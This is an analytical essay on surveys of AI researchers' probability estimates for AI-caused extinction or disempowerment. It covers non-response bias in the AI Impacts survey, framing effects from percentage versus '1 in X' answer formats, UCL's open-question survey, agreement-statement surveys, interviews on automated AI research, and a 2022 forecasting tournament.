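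Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents on characteristics other than opinion. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

The usual way to correct for non-response is to give more weight to the groups that responded less. Here it would change little, because if the median is 5% in each of several groups, it is also 5% in any mixture of them. On the five-outcome question, giving more weight to industry, or to researchers educated in Asia, would leave the median unchanged. On the direct question, giving more weight to researchers educated in Asia, whose median was 10%, could only raise the overall median. Reweighting assumes, however, that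 respondents and non-respondents within each group have similar views. Sceptical engineers in industry may be less likely to respond than worried ones, and public information about their careers wouldn't reveal this.

### How large a bias would change the result

Since the non-respondents' views are unknown, it helps to ask how different they would have to be to change the result. The median for an extremely bad outcome is at least 5% as long as half of all researchers would give it at least 5%. Respondents are 15% of the population and 57.8% of them did so. If N is the percentage of non-respondents who would do so, the population is evenly divided when

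0.15 × 57.8 + 0.85 × N = 50,

which gives N ≈ 48.6. If fewer than about 48.6% of non-respondents would give the worst outcome at least 5%, the median for all the researchers AI Impacts could reach is below 5%.

A gap of nine percentage points between respondents and non-respondents would therefore be enough. Gaps that large exist within the survey, where researchers with at least twenty years in their field differ from respondents as a whole by almost ten points. The difference in response rates would not have to be large either. If half of all researchers would answer 5% or more, and 17.3% of them responded compared with 12.7% of the other half, the survey would get the 57.8% that it did. People who would answer below 5% would then be 82% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, which is a milder imbalance than Grace and colleagues measured for women and for people in industry.

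The same calculation applies to sceptics who refuse because of their views. Suppose that all of them would answer below 5% and that the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. If sceptics are 10% of non-respondents, as AI Impacts guesses, about 53% of all researchers would still give the worst outcome at least a 5% chance, so the median would still be at least 5%. It would fall below 5% if sceptics were more than about 16% of non-respondents. Two refusals out of 12 is 17%, but a sample of 12 is far too small to distinguish 10% from 16%.

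The median of 10% on the loss-of-control version is even more sensitive to non-response. Only 51.4% of those who answered that version gave 10% or more, so the median would drop below 10% if fewer than 49.8% of non-respondents would have done the same.

Non-response bias could also make the published figures too low, as the lower response rate in Asia suggests. But raising the five-outcome median to 10% would take a larger gap between respondents and non-respondents. About 52% of non-respondents would have to give the worst outcome at least a 10% chance, compared with 37.8% of respondents.

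It would take much more non-response bias to make a claim about how many researchers see a substantial risk false than to do the same to a claim about the exact median. The table shows what share of all researchers would give high answers if non-respondents were less likely than respondents to do so.

| Non-respondents' likelihood of giving such an answer, relative to respondents | All researchers giving the worst outcome at least 5% | All researchers giving it at least 10% |
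|---|---|---|
| The same | 58% | 38% |
| 84% as likely | 50% | 33% |
| Half as likely | 33% | 22% |
| A quarter as likely | 21% | 14% |
| None would give one | 9% | 6% |

If non-respondents were only half as likely as respondents to give high answers, a third of researchers would still give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and more than a fifth would give it at least 10%. A difference that large seems unlikely, because the invitation was vague and few people left after seeing the questions. The last row shows the minimum, which assumes that all 15,681 non-respondents would answer below 5%. Even then, more than 1,500 published researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

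AI Impacts concedes that non-response bias is hard to eliminate and suggests measuring it better by paying some invitees much more than $50. If the higher payment brought in many researchers who would otherwise have ignored the invitation, their answers would be the first direct evidence of what non-respondents think.

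## What a 5% answer means

A researcher who believes the chance of catastrophe is about one in twenty should give roughly that answer however the question is asked. When Karger and colleagues (2023) asked members of the public in different ways, the median answer changed by a factor of more than half a million.

### The "1 in X" experiment

*Forecasting Existential Risks*, by Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute and his colleagues, describes a survey of 912 college graduates that they ran alongside a forecasting tournament. The graduates came mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Williams, a co-author.

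The graduates first answered in percentages. Their median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, Karger and colleagues began by showing participants the odds of ten events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk.

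| Event by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as "1 in X" | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

Each reduction is nearly six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Grace and colleagues call the result an extreme example of a framing effect, in which answers change because of how a question is presented rather than what it asks. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that at least one set of answers must be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Since 5% is 750,000 times 1 in 15 million, at least one of those two answers must be off by a factor of at least √750,000, or about 870, whatever the true chance of extinction by 2100.

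The ratio between the two risks hardly changed. In the first pair of medians, extinction from any cause was 2.5 times as likely as extinction from AI, and in the second it was twice as likely. The graduates may have had a fairly stable sense of which risk was larger, but not of how large either was.

A change in the median can also exaggerate how much individuals changed their answers. Suppose five people answer 0%, 0%, 5%, 10% and 20%. In the second format, the first two answer 1 in 100 million, the third answers 1 in 15 million, and the last two don't change. The median falls from 5% to 1 in 15 million, though only one person has changed her answer much. In a real sample, so few people could cause the whole drop only if the answers were split very unusually, but only a comparison of each person's two answers could show how many people changed theirs much.

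### The format and the examples

Karger and colleagues changed both the answer format and the examples that came before it, and either change could have lowered the estimates.

Titotal's explanation is anchoring, the tendency of uncertain estimates to stay near whatever number people have just seen. In one experiment, people who had watched a roulette wheel stop on a high number gave higher estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations. The examples of lightning deaths and future presidents could have drawn the graduates towards tiny numbers in the same way. Even without examples, the phrase "1 in" may remind people of lotteries.

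Asking for a percentage could also anchor people's answers. Most percentages in daily life are between 1 and 100, so someone who considers extinction "very unlikely but possible" may choose a number that seems low on that scale, such as 5. Very small chances are awkward to write as percentages (one in a million is 0.0001%), and *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that counts out of a large number may work better for chances below 1%.

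*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) also warns against comparing "1 in X" chances with different denominators. Some readers think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. Graduates who made this mistake might have typed a huge X to express great concern, which would have lowered the median. A fixed denominator, as in "X in 10 million", would prevent the error.

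A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* proposed a way to test whether the tiny estimates came from the rare events used as examples or from the odds format. One group would see rare events expressed as percentages, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and another would see more familiar events expressed as odds, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five or a 1 in 100 lifetime chance of dying in a car accident. If only the first group gave tiny estimates, the rare examples would be the cause, and if only the second did, the format would be. Another commenter expected the effect to persist with minimal examples and said that people in everyday life mostly encounter odds for very unlikely events.

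Lower answers are not necessarily more accurate. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies a roughly 1 in 13,000 chance of extinction over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. The graduates' 1 in 15 million is more than a thousand times lower. Humans are far more numerous and widespread than most mammals, but they also have nuclear weapons and can engineer viruses. Such a low figure therefore needs a supporting argument, and nobody has shown that the graduates had one.

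According to Morris, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, people are known to misjudge tiny probabilities in both directions. They usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but when asked to think about it, they treat it as much more likely than it is. A survey question about extinction may therefore raise the probability people assign to it. Morris lists several planned studies, including one that would ask people whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as being struck by lightning.

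AI Impacts knew of no replication in October 2025, and none seems to have appeared since. Comparing separate surveys is a poor substitute. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people at a Harvard event chose a range instead of typing a number. Their median answer to an adapted version of the any-cause question was 40–60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers. But these people had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, the wording was slightly different, and they answered more than two years later, so the effect of using ranges is unknown.

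### Whether researchers mean 5%

Nobody has asked the ESPAI's respondents to answer in the "1 in X" format. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the format to affect experts less than the public because most experts already had views on the subject. Grace and colleagues similarly suggest that technical training may protect their respondents from the effect. Both suggestions are plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a much weaker effect on researchers would matter. If the format lowered researchers' answers by four orders of magnitude, rather than the public's six, a median of 5% would become 1 in 200,000.

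AI Impacts doubts that many researchers who entered 5% meant a tiny chance. Someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally choose 0 or 1. The survey results offer some support, since at least a quarter of the people who answered the 100-year version of the question entered 0.1% or less, which shows that respondents could report very small chances.

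This is a good answer to the idea that people rounded a tiny number up to 5. It is a weaker answer to anchoring, because an anchored respondent has only a feeling that the event is unlikely, not a tiny number to round. The percentage scale helps her turn that feeling into a figure.

Titotal describes another way to arrive at 5%, which he calls humility bias. In his example, an imaginary friend named Ed, who knows little about volcanoes, estimates the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that it won't happen, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. Ed has treated his ignorance as evidence that the event is fairly likely. A machine learning researcher who has never studied extinction could easily reason the same way.

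AI Impacts also points out that many researchers gave higher answers, such as 10% or 50%. If 5% really means less than 1%, it is unclear what those answers would mean. AI Impacts argues that it would also be strange if the true distribution had many people above 10% but few around 5%.

Confused answers of 5% could distort the results only so much, because many people gave higher answers. If everyone who answered below 10% meant zero, the mean for the any-cause version would fall from 16.2% to no lower than about 14.4%. The median for the loss-of-control version would still be 10%, since 51% of that group gave at least 10%. The any-cause median would drop to zero, because slightly less than half of that group (47%) gave 10% or more. But it would stay at 5% if about 40 of the people who answered from 5% to just under 10% meant what they typed.

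The median for the five-outcome question is more vulnerable, because only 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The median stays at 5% only if around three-fifths of the people who answered from 5% to just under 10% meant their answers literally.

These calculations take answers of 10% and above at face value, but anchoring could affect those answers too. Someone who thinks in tens may say 10% just to mean that the probability is low, and some people say 50% to mean that they have no idea. The true distribution could also plausibly have few answers near 5%. If some researchers take the danger seriously and others consider it remote, their honest answers would form two groups with a gap between them. Adamczewski found two such clusters in the same survey's forecasts of full automation.

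The remaining evidence is that researchers who had thought more about the subject did not give lower answers. Their answers should have been lower if people say 5% out of confusion when they mean one in a million, and correct this once they think about it more. Grace and colleagues add that people who have thought about AI risk have more practice with low-probability events.

That practice may be the wrong kind, because people who discuss AI risk usually exchange percentages. Years of discussion could make them more attached to a percentage without making them check it against the risk of lightning or car accidents. Titotal suggests that a prominent thinker's offhand 5% can become the moderate position in a community, as others defer to it or adjust it only slightly. The comparison therefore shows that ordinary reflection doesn't reduce the answers, but not that they would stay as high if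 the question used a different format.

With practice, forecasters can learn to distinguish a 2% chance from a 5% chance. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum quotes Jeffrey Friedman, who co-wrote a study of forecasters' precision, as saying that precision improved accuracy most when forecasters described very small probabilities, such as the chance of a mass atrocity. But those forecasters worked on short-run questions whose outcomes soon became known, and most ESPAI respondents have no comparable record.

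One more survey question could test AI Impacts' view. After respondents give a probability, the survey could ask whether the catastrophe is more or less likely than an American dying in a car accident, which has a lifetime chance of about 1 in 100. If a researcher answered 5% and then chose "less likely", that would show the 5% was not a stable belief.

### Forecasts of the same event decades apart

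The ESPAI contains its own evidence that researchers' numbers depend on presentation. It comes from the questions about when machines will outperform people.

AI Impacts asks some respondents about HLMI, which covers every task, and others about full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. An occupation is either a complicated task or a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly so. Yet the forecast date for full automation was later than the one for HLMI by 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 years in the 2022 survey and 69 years in the 2023 survey.

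Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable and estimated when that would happen. A person who had just given a very late date for one occupation could hardly give an earlier date for all occupations. Respondents to the task question had no such reminder of the hardest cases.

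A simpler change to the question also had a large effect. AI Impacts asked a random half of respondents for the probability of HLMI by given years, and the other half for the years by which its probability would reach given levels. The two sets of answers should produce the same curve, but a 50% chance of HLMI was 34 years away in the first group's answers and only 17 in the second's.

Grace and colleagues conclude that when seemingly unimportant changes to a question have large effects, even the average answer is not an accurate guide. This applies to the extinction questions too, but it doesn't show whether those answers are too high or too low. Asking for probabilities rather than years made respondents less confident that HLMI would arrive soon. If it also made them less confident that a catastrophe would happen, the direct question would produce numbers that are too low, but the "1 in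 X" experiment suggests that they may be too high.

The ESPAI's four questions about extinction-level outcomes produced similar medians, which is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one choice of words. But all four questions asked for percentages, so any effect of that format would be present in all four medians. The researchers' date forecasts were most informative where AI Impacts varied the form of the answer, which it has not yet done for extinction.

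### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions were "asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answers to these could support alarming conclusions. He wanted a careful analysis of particular risks and policies to reduce them, rather than a survey focused on how much to worry.

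Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invited "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying how it would happen, what the AI could do or when. In his view, such vague ideas distract from more urgent harms that AI is already causing.

In response to a related concern about people abandoning the survey, AI Impacts has pointed out that half of respondents saw questions about everyday harms before any mention of extinction. This doesn't apply to the other half, and even the first half were still being asked how much to worry, so the point answers the complaint about extinction better than the complaint about worry.

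Dietterich's point about assuming HLMI applies to the five-outcome question but not to the direct question about extinction or disempowerment, which produced medians at least as high. The five-outcome question also offers two good outcomes, to which respondents gave a combined 52% on average, so the questionnaire could produce results that weren't alarming.

Van Erven is right that the any-cause version of the question gives no mechanism, but adding one might raise researchers' estimates, as naming loss of control seems to have done.

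A milder form of Dietterich's objection, which is harder to answer, is that AI Impacts chose the outcome, so respondents had to assign a number to something that some of them might never have mentioned. Morris's account of small probabilities suggests that asking about an unlikely event is enough to make people take it more seriously. Surveys that let researchers name their own worries avoid this problem. Grace told Scientific American that at least one survey should still establish whether researchers consider existential risk a concern, though not to the exclusion of everything else. That is a reasonable defence of asking the question, but it doesn't address the possibility that asking affected the answers.

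### Whether the probabilities have any basis

Some critics argue that no technical basis exists for giving such probabilities at all. Even plentiful data on smaller disasters may not help much.

Titotal uses terrorism to illustrate the difficulty. Researchers found that the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist incidents over about 50 years followed a power law, a regular pattern in which larger attacks are progressively rarer. Extending the pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives about a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next 50 years. Titotal advises against taking this figure seriously, because the recorded attacks cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths and the calculation extends the pattern over seven more. If the trend curved downwards very slightly, the probability could be a thousand times lower. AI has caused too few deaths to provide even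 this kind of trend, and a trend based on current systems would be a poor guide to much more capable ones.

Other ways of estimating the risk also have problems. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* reviews techniques ranging from opinion polls to simple models and fault trees, which break a disaster into the failures that would have to occur first. It finds benefits and limitations in each. A fault tree for AI catastrophe would still need a probability for every step, and most of those would come from expert judgment.

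AI Impacts replies that policy depends on guesses anyway. A government deciding whether to speed up or regulate AI is guessing how large the benefits and harms will be, even if no official writes down a probability. AI Impacts argues that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unacknowledged ones.

The argument shows that governments can't avoid uncertainty, but not that a survey percentage improves their decisions. In a world of eight billion people, the graduates' 2% chance of extinction from AI corresponds to 160 million expected deaths, and their 1 in 30 million chance corresponds to about 270. The first would justify an enormous effort at prevention, while the second might not justify much beyond further study, at least if one counts only people alive today. If the form of the question can determine which answer people give, an official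 who relies on the number is relying partly on how the questionnaire was designed. Titotal concludes that such estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them.

AI Impacts' other reply is that the survey shows some AI researchers do worry about extinction. People have often assumed or claimed that none do, which would be a strong reason for reassurance if it were true. The reply holds even if many answers of 5% are badly calibrated, because it requires only that researchers treat the danger as real. AI Impacts says the forecasts are often better treated as a reason for dedicated analysis than as figures to act on. Dietterich, who doubts that respondents analyse the risks carefully, also wants funding for research that would assess each risk and benefit.

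Repeated surveys may be useful even if the probabilities themselves are unreliable. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger compares them to surveys of inflation expectations, which have polled forecasters since the 1960s. Tracking beliefs about existential risk the same way could show how they change. If asking for percentages inflates the answers by a similar factor in every wave, a rise from 5% to 10% would still indicate growing concern, even though neither number was the right probability.

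## Surveys that ask about worries or agreement

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) let researchers name their own worry, which avoids suggesting extinction to them. About 3% of those who answered named existential risk. This seems hard to reconcile with a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment.

### The University College London survey

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues recruited respondents through arXiv, an online repository where researchers post papers, often before a journal or conference publishes them. They identified 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI-related categories. These papers had 165,226 authors. The team emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them, sent two reminders and offered no payment.

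This pool is wider than the one AI Impacts uses. It includes scientists who apply AI in other fields, social scientists who study it, and people who have never published at a top conference. About 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The questionnaire was only in English, and 8% of those who gave a country worked in China.

O'Donovan and colleagues give the survey's response rate as 7.6%, counting every survey that someone started. AI Impacts puts it at 4%, which matches the 4,260 responses that O'Donovan and colleagues analysed. The table shows both rates alongside the 2023 wave of the ESPAI.

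| | UCL, 2024 | ESPAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 99,516 | 18,459 |
| Opened or started the survey | 7.6% | 17.7% |
| Reached the end | 5.3% | 14% |
| Included in the results | 4.3% | 15% |

The ESPAI did better on every row. AI Impacts also objects that the UCL team reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias and dropped a fifth of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues' later paper explains that they kept only people who had ticked "yes" on the consent form. They accept that some self-selection is likely, but nobody knows whether it raised or lowered the share naming existential risk.

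The first results appeared in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). The survey recorded researchers' worries in mid-2024. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out that this was before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

### How the team counted worries

The open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", received written replies from 3,718 people. Topic-sorting software didn't help, so the team sorted the answers by hand. One researcher drew up categories from a tenth of the answers, and the team revised them into a final list of 51 codes. Each answer could have up to three codes. Karanam, the main coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories. The table shows the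 four most common worries and the five closest to the ESPAI's extinction questions.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The code for existential risk applies to 3.4% of the 3,718 non-blank answers, or about 126 people. The percentages for all the codes add to about 137%, which confirms that each is a share of answers and that many answers have more than one code. Those 126 people are 3.0% of all 4,260 respondents, so the figure rounds to 3% with either denominator.

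Existential risk ranks sixteenth, but no worry was common. Malicious use, at the top, had only about three times as many mentions.

The figure also depends on how the coders defined their categories. The ESPAI combines extinction and disempowerment in one question, while the UCL team coded them separately and also had codes for alignment, advanced AI and unspecified safety fears. Because one answer can have several codes, the share with at least one of these five is between 4% and 12%, which is still a small minority.

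Most of the codes describe a cause of harm, whereas the ESPAI asks about an outcome. Someone who wrote "misuse" may have been thinking of students cheating or of terrorists engineering a virus, and Karanam notes that few people who worried about misuse gave a specific case. Some people who feared an extinction-level event may therefore have been counted under other codes, but there is no way to tell how many.

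### The case against asking for probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that surveys asking researchers for predictions "mask the uncertainty and diversity" that are normal in science. In their view, the ESPAI treats its respondents as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They add that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. They also cite earlier sociological work suggesting that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. A percentage could make a hesitant answer look like a considered estimate.

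The complaint that probabilities hide the diversity of researchers' views applies more to reports that give only the median than to the data, since answers to the any-cause version of the ESPAI's direct question run from 0% to 100%. The complaint about uncertainty is stronger, because a respondent could answer "5%" after long study or as a quick guess. But open questions have the same problem. One UCL respondent wrote "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction", which doesn't show how likely that person thought it was or how sure they were.

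Their best point is about the frame. The UCL result is good evidence that most ESPAI respondents would not have brought up extinction if AI Impacts had not asked about it. The UCL question has a frame too, because it presumes a worry and asks for only one. (In reply, 1.4% wrote that nothing worried them.)

The open question is not enough to support O'Donovan and colleagues' further conclusion that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, although the team did not define the term. Researchers can expect such systems and still worry most about faked videos in the next election.

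### Naming a worry and estimating a chance

Asking people for their top worry reveals little about their other worries. In the UCL survey, only 8.8% of respondents named misinformation in the open question, but Tech Brew reports that 77% ticked it on a list of possible harms. Similarly, 3.4% named existential risk as their top worry, but the share who are concerned about it at all could be far larger.

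A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction may, without contradiction, name misinformation as her main worry because it is already happening, it has fooled her relatives, and she knows what she would do about it. If every researcher gave extinction a 10% chance and named the harm they considered most likely, nobody would name extinction.

The survey results would conflict if people chose their top worry by expected harm. For someone who is certain that misinformation will do damage and considers extinction a thousand times worse, a 5% probability of extinction has 50 times the expected harm of misinformation (0.05 × 1,000, against 1 × 1). By that rule, most people who gave extinction 5% should have named it as their top worry, and at least half of the ESPAI's respondents gave extinction or disempowerment 5% or more.

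The risks that most worry experts don't always seem to be the ones they rate as most severe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who picked the three kinds of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030 and rated the severity of risks in their own areas of expertise. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top on both measures, but overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth out of 24 as a concern and only twentieth in severity. The study offers salience, or how readily something comes to mind, as one explanation. The comparison is imperfect because every expert chose concerns from the whole list, while only specialists rated each risk's severity.

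If researchers firmly believed in a 5% chance of extinction, more than 3% of them might be expected to mention it. The low share fits the suspicion that some ESPAI respondents came up with their number on the spot and rarely think about it otherwise, but it isn't evidence about what the right number is.

In the 2023 ESPAI, AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. Grace and colleagues report that 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". On its own, that result would probably make the researchers seem dismissive. But someone can think that most public fears are confused and still see a real danger, and the same sample gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of at least 5%.

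To find a conflict between the surveys, a survey team would have to measure the same thing twice. It could put the any-cause question to a new random sample of the authors UCL invited. If their median were 0.1%, that would contradict the ESPAI's 5%, and the team would first need to investigate the difference in who took part. It could also ask the same people both kinds of question. If many who answered 5% also agreed that AI poses no realistic threat to human survival, they would not believe their own estimate. A more demanding test would ask which harm from AI matters most, considering both likelihood and severity. People who gave extinction a 5% chance but chose misinformation would either not believe their estimate or not consider extinction much worse than misinformation.

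### Agreeing that a catastrophe is plausible

Other surveys present a statement and ask whether respondents agree. The best-known example on catastrophe is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022). In May and June 2022, months before the launch of ChatGPT, it surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. It asked whether they agreed it was "plausible" that decisions by AI or machine learning systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

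Of the respondents who took a side, 36% agreed. That includes those who chose "weakly agree", as respondents were instructed to do if they leaned even slightly that way. The scale had no neutral point, but respondents could call the question ill-posed or say they didn't know enough, and the percentage excludes those answers. The respondents were 327 researchers with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of everyone who qualified.

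The item drew a lot of criticism from respondents. Some said the comparison to nuclear war was far too strong and that they would have agreed with a milder statement. Michael and colleagues infer from this that 36% understates how many are seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. Others objected to the word "decisions", arguing that whatever a system does results from people's choices about its data, design and use. A respondent with that view might disagree with the statement but still expect the same catastrophe and blame the developers for it.

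Neither group of critics raised the main obstacle to reading the 36% as a measure of risk, which is the word "plausible". It sets no threshold. A person agrees if her probability is higher than whatever level she considers plausible, and that level may be 1% for her and 20% for a colleague. Two very different groups could produce the same result:

- Everyone gives the catastrophe a 3% chance, and 36% of them consider 3% enough to call it plausible.
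- 64% give it no chance at all, and 36% give it a 50% chance.

The mean probability is 3% in one group and 18% in the other. The word "could" weakens the statement further, since agreeing requires only thinking that such an outcome is possible. The 36% in the 2022 survey is close to the 41% of ESPAI respondents who in 2023 gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance within 100 years, but the similarity means little. The 2022 survey also asked about a different event, since a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people and humanity could still recover.

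People may agree with such a statement for different reasons. Michael and colleagues found a group of opinions, which they called "deep learning pessimism", in which belief in a possible catastrophe tended to go with the view that much NLP research is of doubtful scientific value. People with both views may fear reliance on systems that don't work, while others may fear systems that are too capable. The grouping accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers, and belief in a possible catastrophe also tended to go with the belief that general AI matters. Michael and colleagues describe the answers as partly "signaling", a way for respondents to show which camp they belong to.

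Views about what people should do are even weaker evidence of the probabilities they assign. In Field's survey, 77% of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and in the survey Sandle reported in November 2026, a majority favored slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone who puts the danger at 1% could consistently hold both views.

### Interviews about automating AI research

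For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at a frontier AI company (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI), nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

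Their reasons concerned speed more than any particular disaster. In 18 of the transcripts, participants said automated research would make other AI risks worse by bringing more capable systems sooner. In 17, participants feared that regulators and institutions would fall behind. Six raised the danger that whoever automated research first could gain lasting power over everyone else. Few of these concerns amount to extinction, and "severe and urgent" is a ranking, so the interviews provide no probability to compare with 5%.

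The figure of 20 out of 25 is also not an estimate for the field as a whole, because nearly everyone approached had a connection to the subject. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they found by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion", by approaching people from workshops on related topics, and through personal contacts, including some from a training programme in AI safety. They also sought out sceptics. The order of the interview questions could have made the risk more salient, since the question comparing this risk with others came eleventh, after a long discussion of how AI might speed up its own development. Field and colleagues then used Anthropic's model Claude to sort the transcripts by how high a priority each participant gave the risk.

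The interviews are more informative about a split between companies and universities. Most researchers at frontier companies saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. All the company researchers described regular discussions of the subject at work. One PhD student said that an academic who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

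Twenty of the 25 participants considered the risk among the most severe and urgent, so at least four of the nine academics must have done so. Participants offered several explanations for the difference between academics and company researchers. Company researchers have watched progress up close, and people who already believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for these companies. The companies also depend on investors and have a reason to exaggerate, while academic culture rewards criticism. These explanations could all be true, and 25 interviews can't show how much each contributes.

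Larger surveys show no such divide over extinction. The ESPAI's median was 5% in both industry and academia, and Karanam found that the same share of each group named existential risk. But "industry" in those surveys covers any company that employs AI researchers, so a difference confined to five frontier companies could easily disappear in the average.

### What each format can show

Of these formats, only a probability can be used to calculate expected harm or be compared with a forecaster's answer to the same question. It is also the only one that lets a researcher distinguish a 1% danger from a 30% one.

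An open question can turn up worries that the survey team would not have thought to list. In the UCL survey, 5.4% were worried about the public misunderstanding AI, 5.1% about hype, and 1.0% about progress stalling. More of these researchers worried about hype than about existential risk, which a question about extinction would not have revealed.

Agreement statements work for claims that have no probability, such as that governments should regulate a technology. They are also quick to answer, which let Michael and colleagues ask respondents to guess how many of their peers would agree with each one. On average, respondents guessed that 47% would agree that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% did. A similar question about extinction could show whether researchers keep quiet about the risk because they wrongly think their peers would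 dismiss it.

In an interview, a researcher can explain an answer and say what would change it. Milestones or evidence of this kind come up in 22 of the 25 transcripts. One professor's example was a model that could write 10,000 lines of code without an error. Interviewing the same people again after such a milestone would show whether they had changed their minds.

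## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

A forecasting tournament collects a probability from each participant, as the ESPAI does, along with their reasons for it. The organisers set a deadline for each event and define it precisely enough that someone can later check whether it happened. Whether fewer than 5,000 humans are alive, for example, is much easier to verify than whether humanity has lost control of its future. Organisers may also pay for accuracy or persuasive arguments, and let participants revise their probabilities after reading one another's reasons.

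A tournament's figure can therefore differ from the ESPAI's 5% even if the tournament's forecasters and the survey's respondents hold the same views. Setting a deadline and defining the event more narrowly should each lower the probabilities people give, while months of thought could raise or lower them.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, finishing a month before the launch of ChatGPT. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other threats to humanity. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote an account of the AI results with the institute, participants went through four stages, refining their forecasts and written reasons in teams. Each team also summarised its main arguments.

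Rewarding accurate forecasts of extinction is difficult because nobody would be alive to receive the reward if it happened. For dates after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and were scored on how well they predicted the forecasts of other experts and superforecasters. This rewards participants for understanding views they don't share, but only indirectly for getting their own probabilities right.

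The table shows the median probabilities that AI will cause a catastrophe or human extinction. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
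| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts considered extinction from AI by 2100 about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and a catastrophe from AI by then almost six times as likely. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million, so they were willing to give very small probabilities.

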